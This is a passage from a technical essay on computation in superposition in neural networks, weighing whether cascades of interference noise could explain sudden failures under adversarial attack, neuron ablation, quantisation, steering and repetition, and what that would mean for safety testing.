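Each row covers six matrices, four in the attention block and two in the feed-forward block. A matrix therefore has about 415 pieces on average, far fewer than the 3,072 neurons in a feed-forward block. This agrees with Bushnaq's earlier observation. A rotation circuit has three pieces per layer, so the hand-built network had 1,671 pieces for 1,000 neurons.

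The count could be too low for several reasons. It includes only pieces whose average importance was above one in a million, so it could miss a circuit for a very rare fact. One piece can also represent several circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a small ping-pong network in which eight pieces could represent 64 circuits. They added a penalty to discourage such merging, but still saw signs of pieces doing two unrelated jobs. A reader of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* objected that the most important circuits are probably useful on many tokens, while the method looks for pieces that few tokens need. In the paper's online discussion, a co-author acknowledged that the method would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if every token used all of them.

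The pieces that a token doesn't need still affect the output. The original model's loss was 2.71. The decomposed model's loss was 2.72 with all its pieces and 2.94 with only the needed ones, a level the original had reached after 12% of its training. An adversary that chose which unneeded pieces to remove could do much more damage. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues note that an adversary can exploit interference noise in unused circuits, though they think a better decomposition would be considerably more robust.

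### Few circuits can still mean a high load

Having fewer pieces than neurons doesn't guarantee a low load, because the noise at a silent neuron also depends on how many circuits are active. In the hand-built design, it grows with z × T(d/D)². Suppose each circuit has d pieces in a matrix, the matrix has P pieces in total, and the current token needs a of them. Then T = P/d and z = a/d, so

z × T × (d/D)² = aP/D².

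The circuit width cancels out, so we don't have to know how the pieces group into circuits. D² is the number of weights in the matrix.

For the main rotation network with one active circuit, this gives 3 × 1,671/1,000,000, or 0.0050. With 250 circuits, the maximum under Linsefors's guideline, it gives 0.0023. If the pieces were spread evenly, each matrix in the fourth layer of the language model would have about 579 pieces, 15 of them needed per token. The matrix leading into the feed-forward neurons has 768 × 3,072 weights, so the result is 0.0038. The first three layers give 0.0019, 0.0002 and 0.0011.

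This is a rough comparison, not a published estimate. It leaves out the margins, the number of neurons that each piece writes to, and the signals from earlier layers that remain in the residual stream. Still, it puts the fourth layer in the range where the hand-built network had problems, because the language model has several times as many pieces active at once. The case for a low load therefore requires few circuits to be active at once, as well as few circuits in total.

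Larger models could be safer. If the number of pieces grew in proportion to the width and the number active stayed the same, the load would halve each time the width doubled. The load would not change if the number of pieces grew with the square of the width instead.

### How a model could know so much with so few circuits

Language models store so many facts that a small number of circuits may seem implausible. Linsefors and Bushnaq suggested two explanations but strongly warned that they were speculating. First, facts with the same answer can share a look-up. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" don't need separate circuits, because one group of neurons can respond to every prompt that should end in "Paris". Second, look-ups may be shallow, leaving few layers for errors to build up in.

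Networks can also memorise facts without much superposition. *Computation in Superposition*, a post about networks that memorise the names of eight athletes, reports that trained networks can combine superposition with encodings that avoid it. It reduces one such encoding to a hand-built network that stores any number of name pairs with two neurons. Two neurons can distinguish many names only by their exact output values, so in a fixed range the gaps between values shrink as the list grows. Noise could make such a network produce the wrong name, but the network would have almost no silent neurons for noise to switch on.

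These explanations fit a low circuit count, but they don't show that large models memorise facts this way. A shared look-up still has to recognise every prompt that should trigger it. Its output also goes into the residual stream, where later layers can read any noise in it.

### Whether training produces computation in superposition

Toy networks give a cleaner test, because researchers know which functions the network should compute. In 2025, Dan Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons on 100 features, each with a value between −1 and 1 when present. For each feature x, the network had to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection supplied the x, so the neurons only had to compute the ReLU. A network that ignores a feature's ReLU has an average squared error of 1/6 when that feature is present. Computing 50 ReLUs exactly and ignoring the other 50 would give an average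 of 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error and treated all the features alike, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) traced the trained network's advantage over the simple solution to the residual connection. The network stored its features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions. These directions overlapped slightly, so the residual connection mixed small amounts of the other features into each one. The neurons could reduce the error (to about 0.06, according to a blog post with the same title) by cancelling this mixing instead of computing more ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing from the task, the advantage vanished. When they trained a network with the mixing and then continued training without it, the error immediately returned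 to that of the simple solution.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then removed the residual connection. Their 50-neuron network, described earlier, learned all 100 functions only when training minimised the fourth power of the error (L4 loss) instead of its square (L2 loss).

To see why the exponent matters, suppose a neuron can either compute one feature exactly and leave an error of 1 on another, or compute both with an error of 0.75 on each.

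| Solution | Sum of squared errors | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| One feature exact, the other ignored | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both features approximate | 1.13 | 0.63 |

Ignoring a feature gives a lower squared error than sharing a neuron, but sharing gives a lower error when errors are raised to the fourth power. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how unevenly the error was spread by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error. They got 0.999 with squared error, and 0.028 to 0.046 with exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. By the fourth-power measure, the best solution without sharing had about 26 times the error of the trained network.

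They also tested whether the shared neurons identify the features by moving one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. The network's strongest output switched to the second feature every time. This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in one layer.

Borobia and colleagues found a similar split in 400 small networks trained on one family of tasks. Interference between features was within 0.02% of the theoretical minimum with L4 loss, but 19 to 32 times the minimum with L2 loss.

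Language models instead train on cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving the correct next token a low probability. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that when the overlaps between token directions are small, cross-entropy grows roughly with their squares. This makes cross-entropy closer to L2 loss, under which the 50-neuron network didn't share its neurons. But cross-entropy applies to the model's final output and not to each circuit separately, so the toy result is weak evidence about language models.

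Squared error doesn't always prevent sharing either. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained one-layer networks to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, a task called universal AND. The networks usually had 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs, and three inputs were present at a time. Newgas used a loss based on squared error but gave the rare cases with one or both inputs present as much total weight as the common case with neither. The networks solved the task with far fewer neurons than pairs.

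Each neuron gave every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs present, their outputs are:

| Inputs present | A: both weights 0.1 | B: only the first 0.1 | C: only the second 0.1 | D: neither 0.1 | 4(A + D − B − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
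| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two inputs. Every neuron contributes to every pair, and averaging over many neurons reduces the noise from other inputs. The networks learned this dense solution even when they had enough neurons to give each pair its own. With ten or more inputs present, training began to produce cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying by 0.4.

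A dense circuit of this kind would be fragile in the middle of a deep network. If the smaller weight is three times as common as the larger one, as in Newgas's typical values, about 42% of the neurons are clearly on when three inputs are present. Another 42% have a total of exactly zero, so any positive noise would switch them on.

Linsefors's unfinished experiment suggests that training would avoid this solution in later layers. When the inputs were noisy, training connected each circuit to only a few neurons. Newgas's networks received clean inputs and had no later layer in which the largest errors described in *Circuits in Superposition 2* could appear. Using fewer neurons per circuit reduces the noise each neuron receives but leaves fewer copies to average over. If Linsefors's result holds in deeper networks, training would limit at least part of the load by itself.

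### Evidence that real models use superposition

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes how superposition affects the connections between features. Suppose a feature in one layer should influence only one feature in the next. If the features within each layer share neurons, the first feature also gets small, useless connections, called interference weights, to many other features in the next layer. Noise could spread through such connections in a cascade.

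Olah and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks from different random starting points. The useful connections agreed between the two networks, but the interference weights did not. The same pattern had appeared in earlier work at Anthropic on a one-layer language model, where many connections from features to output tokens made no sense. For some features, the useful and useless connections overlapped in size, so small connections can't simply be discarded as noise. Olah and colleagues call their note "very preliminary". The evidence from the language model also concerns the final step from features to output tokens, after which noise has no more layers to pass through.

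Scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as the model grows, suggest that much larger models also use superposition. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, all the features share the dimensions, and the average squared overlap between two features is inversely proportional to the model's width. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss that the overlaps cause. Across four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss that depends on size was inversely proportional to the width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's prediction of 1. The overlaps between the language models' token directions also shrank at about the predicted rate.

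Those directions come from the output matrix, which has to fit tens of thousands of tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. This is strong evidence that the models store tokens in superposition, but it doesn't show how many circuits run in the earlier layers. The toy model has no such layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in those layers adds its own loss, which they suppose shrinks at a similar rate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* that superposition can also speed up training, by up to ten times in their toy model. But they imposed the superposition with a fixed random compression, so the result doesn't show that training would produce it.

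The sparse autoencoders that Borobia and colleagues measured have between 4.5 and 85 times as many features as dimensions. Those ratios don't measure a model's load, because researchers choose an autoencoder's size. The features do reflect something the model learned. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model had less interference than those trained on the real model in all ten layers compared, and were within 0.7% of the theoretical minimum. But this result is still about how models store features.

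A model could store features in heavy superposition and still run few circuits, because the number of features it can store grows much faster with width than the number of circuits it can run.

### Measuring the load of a real model

To calculate a real model's load, researchers would need the number of circuits in each layer, the number active at once, the number of neurons each circuit uses, and the margins of the neurons that should be silent. They could estimate much of this with Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition. For each input, they would run the model once in full and once with only the pieces needed to process it. The difference in a neuron's total input between the two runs would estimate its interference noise, and the distance between its total input in the second run and its threshold would estimate its margin. Comparing the noise with the margin would show how many silent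 neurons are close to switching on.

The 67-million-parameter model has no exact thresholds, because it uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that lets small signals through on both sides of zero. Researchers would have to choose a cut-off below which they treat a neuron as inactive. They would also need a more complete decomposition, since any needed piece it missed would look like noise.

The average of 205 pieces per token doesn't show how many the most demanding tokens need, and those tokens are the most likely to cause an overload. Testing on text full of rare facts would help to find circuits that are seldom active on ordinary text. Repeating the measurements in wider models would show whether the number of circuits grows in proportion to the number of neurons or closer to its square.

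## Whether sudden failures of behaviour come from cascades

Sudden failures could also be evidence of cascades. If a deployed model could overload, its output would stay normal up to some level of load or outside disturbance. Just above that level, many neurons that should be silent would switch on, and within a few layers the activations would carry little information about the input. This would happen sooner on inputs that activate many features at once.

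Researchers have documented several kinds of sudden failure in trained networks. Suddenness alone is weak evidence of a cascade, because a threshold or the final choice of token can turn a gradual change inside a network into an abrupt change in its output.

### Four signatures

Four measurements would help to distinguish a cascade from other failures:

| Measurement | Runaway cascade | Other failures |
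|---|---|---|
| Fraction of neurons that are on | Jumps well above its usual level | Stays about the same, or falls |
| Growth of the error with depth | Faster than linear | Steady, or all at once in a damaged layer |
| First neurons to go wrong | Gates that should be off | Neurons that should be on, or both kinds together |
| Effect of the number of active features | Failures concentrate on inputs with many | Little or none |

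The hand-built rotation network showed all four to some degree, although ordinary interference between active circuits also contributed to the last.

No single signature is enough to show that a cascade caused a sudden failure. Errors can grow exponentially with depth even in a network without thresholds, if every layer amplifies every difference. Inputs with many active features also tend to be harder, so a model may fail on them for reasons unrelated to noise.

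### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give the wrong answer. In a typical case, a classifier mislabels a photograph that looks unaltered to a person. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition contributes to this weakness and may be its main cause. They also argue that the errors compound, because false activations in one layer produce more in the next.

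The first part of the argument holds because interference from many features mostly cancels when the changes are random, but an attacker can make it add up. Suppose 400 absent features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. If the strengths of all 400 change by 0.05 in random directions, the target's read-out typically changes by 0.05. If an attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of the overlap, the read-out changes by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, as if the target were fully present. A margin much larger than the effect of random noise may therefore give no protection against an attack.

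Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, using the toy model of Elhage and colleagues with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They then attacked the networks with input changes a tenth as large as an average input. Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features as opposite pairs, which interfere only negatively. A follow-up, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), also treats positive overlaps as the harmful ones.

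When Gorton and Lewis added attacked inputs to the training data, their toy networks became more robust and used less superposition. But these networks compress their input once and reconstruct it, so they can't show errors compounding over many layers. To look for compounding, they used ResNet18, an image classifier, and counted active features at five depths with sparse autoencoders, using 100,000 images for each condition. They used two attacks, one that changed the image in a single step and one that refined the change over many steps.

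| Depth | Active features, clean images | Single-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The excess under the multi-step attack grows from 12% at the first depth to 179% at the last, which is consistent with a cascade. Under the single-step attack, the excess starts larger, at 28%, but shrinks to 2% by the last stage. If false activations generally caused more false activations, this excess should have grown too. The multi-step attack repeatedly adjusts the image using gradients from the whole network, so it can find changes whose effects add up in the last stage without any runaway. An autoencoder may also need more features to describe unfamiliar activations, even if the network isn't overloaded.

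Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in ResNet18 directly, so they couldn't measure how much of its vulnerability superposition causes. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show that superposition can cause vulnerability even without thresholds. Their main toy network has two matrices and no ReLU. The first matrix, Wₑ, compresses the input, and the second reads out a score for each class. To move an input from class j to class k, the most effective change of a given size is proportional to

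Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where w_j and w_k are the directions that read out the two classes. The attack therefore changes every part of the input that overlaps with the difference between these directions, including parts that are evidence for neither class. Attacks found by computer search closely matched this formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. As the feature directions of two networks became more alike, the share of attacks that worked on both rose from 5% to 98%. A network without thresholds has no silent neurons to switch on, so vulnerability to attack is not in itself a sign of a cascade.

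Robustness doesn't always come with less superposition either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) measures a layer's effective number of features as e^H, where H is the entropy of the features' shares of the layer's total activity. Ten equally active features count as ten, and rarely used features add little. Training on adversarial inputs raised this number when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, and lowered it when the task was hard or the network was small.

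### Collapse after removing a few neurons

Removing a few neurons can destroy a language model's abilities. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and set the top-ranked neurons to zero one at a time. They stopped when perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen at least tenfold. In Qwen2.5-72B, removing three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to 22,000. In Qwen2.5-32B, they had to remove 45 neurons, and perplexity reached only about 100.

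For two smaller models, they removed every combination of the four critical neurons:

| Critical neurons removed | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,600,000 | 390,000 |

Qin and colleagues call this a phase transition and suggest that the critical neurons form a tightly coupled circuit. Redundancy is a simpler explanation. If later layers need a certain signal and any one of the four neurons can supply enough of it, removing three does little harm, but removing the fourth eliminates the signal. The failure would then be sudden even without feedback. In addition, setting neurons to zero removes activity, whereas a cascade starts with too much of it.

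The collapse doesn't seem to depend on the input, whereas one caused by an overload should. Qin and colleagues found the same critical neurons with any text of more than ten tokens, in all five languages they tried. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a similar result for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images and text. The same five neurons were critical for ten kinds of object, and without them the model produced only end-of-sentence markers, whether or not the input included an image. Another model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after losing at least 1,200 neurons.

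The missing signal might be what researchers call "massive activations". In many language models, a few dimensions of the residual stream hold extremely large values at certain tokens, often the first, and these values barely change from one input to another. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) compares them to built-in biases and notes that disturbing the weights tied to them makes performance collapse. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces them in Llama-2 to a few "super neurons" in an early feed-forward block. These neurons respond strongly to the first token and write to a few dimensions.

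The large values are linked to attention sinks, tokens that receive much of a model's attention regardless of their meaning. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the first feed-forward block's output at the first token of LLaMA3 8B prevented sinks from forming at any depth. Without a sink, that attention has to go to ordinary tokens, which might add unwanted signals to the residual stream. These signals could in principle start a cascade in later layers. Counting the active neurons after the removal could show whether this happens, which perplexity can't.

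### Rounding the weights too coarsely

Quantisation saves memory by rounding a model's weights to a small set of values, such as 16 at 4 bits per weight or four at 2 bits. The rounding adds error throughout the network, so quantised models are a natural place to look for an overload. Many models work well at 4 bits and fail at 2. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three Polish-focused models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on 67 tool-use tasks. Their success rates ranged from 19% to 81% at 8 bits, but all three rates fell sharply between 3 bits and 2.

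Part of this sharpness may come from the large steps between settings. If the allowed values are evenly spaced over a fixed range, the gaps between them are 2.1 times as wide at 3 bits as at 4, and five times as wide at 2 bits, so a steep but smooth decline could look like a sudden failure. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that one kind of damage, a loss of smoothness in the model's responses, gets worse as the number of bits falls. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "phase transition" at 2 bits, where models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed at every task, but those with at least 4 billion could keep some abilities if the rounding was done carefully.

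In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of quantised models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, as they recalled facts. At 4 bits, the correct answer usually stayed near the top of the model's ranking even when it was no longer first. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero. More than 30% of the gates, which control whether neurons pass on their signals, received an input of the wrong sign, and only about 18% of the most active neurons were the same as in the original model.

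A cascade would also put many gates in the wrong state, but another experiment suggests that the rounding damaged each layer directly. Zhou and colleagues kept the first layers at 8 or 4 bits, so that the first 2-bit layer received nearly correct input. The activations closely matched those of the original model up to that layer, then stopped matching immediately, whereas a cascade would need several layers to build up from small errors. If the errors in the gates' inputs were random, they would have to be about 1.4 times as large as the inputs for 30% of the signs to be wrong.

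They also rounded only the first few layers to 2 bits and left the rest intact. This table shows accuracy on facts that the 4-bit model could still recall:

| Layers rounded to 2 bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| First | 65% |
| First two | 42% |
| First three | 25% |
| First four | 11% |
| First six | 2.5% |

Each additional damaged layer removed between a third and three-fifths of the remaining correct answers, with no sudden drop at any layer. The intact layers didn't repair the damage, so noise might still have grown in them. Following the false activations through the intact layers would be a good test for a cascade, because those layers' weights contain no rounding errors.

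Rounding errors at 4 bits accumulate across layers. Keeping just the first two layers of Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits recovered 68% of the answers that the 4-bit version had lost. *Cross-Layer Error Compensation and Finite-Sample Feature-Statistics Matching for Extreme Low-Bit Quantization* (2026) describes this accumulation with a linear formula that updates the total error at each layer. In a linear formula, halving all the rounding errors halves the final error, so errors can compound without a threshold at which the final error suddenly jumps.

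### Pushing activations too hard

Steering also works only up to a certain strength. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports coherent text up to a strength of 0.4 on its own scale and gibberish above that. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B at once. All 313 responses passed a coherence check at a strength of 1, but at higher strengths many responses degenerated into repeated markers or almost empty text. The researchers state that these results don't establish a phase transition.

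Steadily increasing the steering strength can change a model's output abruptly, simply because of how the model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose a prompt gives one token a score 3 points higher than another's, and each unit of steering strength adds 1 point to the second token's score. If these are the only two tokens, the second has a probability of 12% at strength 1, 50% at strength 3, 88% at strength 5 and 98% at strength 7. At higher strengths, the prompt has little effect on the output. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives failures of this kind from a simplified model of next-token prediction. In that model, steering too strongly concentrates the probability on a few tokens or makes the output stop depending on the prompt.

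The degradation measured on Qwen3.6-27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also looks gradual. As the strength of a uniform push increased, the activations moved steadily further from their target and the text became less coherent. When a method steers many layers at once, the disturbance doesn't have to sustain itself, so the result provides little evidence about feedback. In the earlier experiments with single pushes, the model usually moved into another normal basin.

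### Repetition loops

Language models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach their length limit. Such a loop reinforces itself, as a cascade does, but the feedback comes through the generated text. Farid studied loops in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, with the most probable next token chosen at every step. In each model, 37 of 40 prompts led to a loop.

Farid compares a loop to a well that gets deeper while a particle sits in it. The well's depth is Δ, the gap between the score of the loop's next token and that of its closest rival. The model is e^(−Δ/T) times as likely to pick the rival as to continue the loop, where T is the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. Each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the context, which raises the probability the model assigns to continuing the phrase.

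| Repetition | Median smallest gap in GPT-2 | Chance of escape at that token (T = 0.5, one rival) |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.36 | 33% |
| 6th | 2.33 | 0.9% |
| 20th | 3.63 | 0.07% |

The last column applies the formula to the measured gaps. In most loops the gap eventually levels off, so escape is still possible but can take a very long time. Loops were harder to escape in larger models. The temperature that gave a 50% chance of escape within 16 repetitions rose from 0.43 in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to 0.64 in one with a billion.

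Farid's explanation of repetition loops describes a different mechanism from a cascade. A typical loop in GPT-2 is 23 tokens long, and the model makes a full pass through its layers for each token. The loop therefore becomes harder to escape over dozens of passes, while a cascade would develop within one. Farid's explanation also doesn't involve silent neurons switching on. When Farid cut the text back to the start of a loop and sampled again at a temperature of 0.5, the exact loops disappeared, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive. Farid attributes this to a trap stored in the context.

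A cascade could also cause repetition if the overloaded activations made the model produce the same token every time. The text would then probably turn to nonsense immediately, whereas an ordinary loop starts with a sensible phrase.

### Damage that builds up gradually

Not all damage to a language model leads to sudden failure. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared a damaged 13-billion-parameter model with people who had language difficulties after a stroke. They damaged one layer at a time by adding random noise to some of its weights, in proportion to each weight's size, then gave the model clinical tests of picture naming and sentence completion.

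With low noise in 10% to 20% of a layer's weights, the model answered almost everything correctly. At 30% to 50%, it increasingly gave wrong words, some of them related in meaning to the right one. At 60% to 90%, it often gave no answer. The researchers also used patients' data to predict the location of brain damage from a pattern of errors. When they applied this method to the model's errors, in about two-thirds of conditions the predicted damage was more like that of patients with similar errors than that of random patients.

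The gradual decline is an average over many layers and noise levels. If the model collapsed abruptly in each case but at different levels of damage, the average would still fall smoothly. Before comparing the model with patients, the researchers excluded conditions with more than 95% of answers missing, which they took as a sign of collapse. They also suggest that missing answers may reflect a general breakdown in generating text, unlike the more specific problems that silence patients.

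Qin and colleagues also found that perplexity rose gradually when they set as many as 1,000 random neurons to zero in three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. Losing ordinary neurons was therefore far less harmful than losing the few critical ones. Interference noise is also spread over many neurons, but it can switch them on as well as off, so the comparison is only partial.

### What cascades would mean for safety testing

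None of these failures clearly shows the signatures of a cascade. The closest match is the growth in active features under the multi-step attack on ResNet18, which has other plausible explanations. Most of the experiments measured the output or overall error, so they can't rule out a cascade either. The reason to test models differently is therefore precaution.

If cascades do occur, tests on typical inputs could easily miss them. Suppose one input in 100,000 overloads a model. A test with 1,000 inputs would have about a 1% chance of including such an input, and a test would need about 300,000 inputs to have a 95% chance. A service that handled ten million requests a day would receive about 100 such inputs in that time. The average error count would also be misleading if errors cluster on rare inputs, as Li and colleagues found in their simulations.

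Ordinary training may not remove the problem. Gorton and Lewis suggest thinking of ordinary training as reducing average interference, and of training on attacks as reducing the worst case. If an overload added 10 to the loss on one token in a million, it would raise the average loss by only 0.00001, so preventing it would barely improve the average that training minimises.

Testers could instead look for overloads by combining more and more unrelated subjects, languages and tasks in one prompt. Long or complicated prompts can cause failures for many other reasons, so testers would also need to record activations and check that the model can handle each part on its own.

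Developers could also monitor the fraction of active neurons in each layer while a model is in use. This should make a full runaway easy to detect, but the early signs would be harder to spot. In the minimal model of the feedback loop, only about 0.3% of the neurons that should be silent are active when the network reaches its limit. If the normal fraction of active neurons varies by a percentage point between inputs, a monitor would miss such a small increase. Demanding inputs may also activate more neurons without any malfunction, so developers would need to compare each reading with what is normal for similar inputs.

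Quantising a model for deployment adds noise, so the deployed version may tolerate less interference. A model that handles a demanding prompt at full precision might overload on it at 4 bits. Repeating the same tests at several precisions would also help to identify a cascade. If cascades cause the failures, a more coarsely rounded model should fail with fewer active features, and the fraction of active neurons should jump at each failure.
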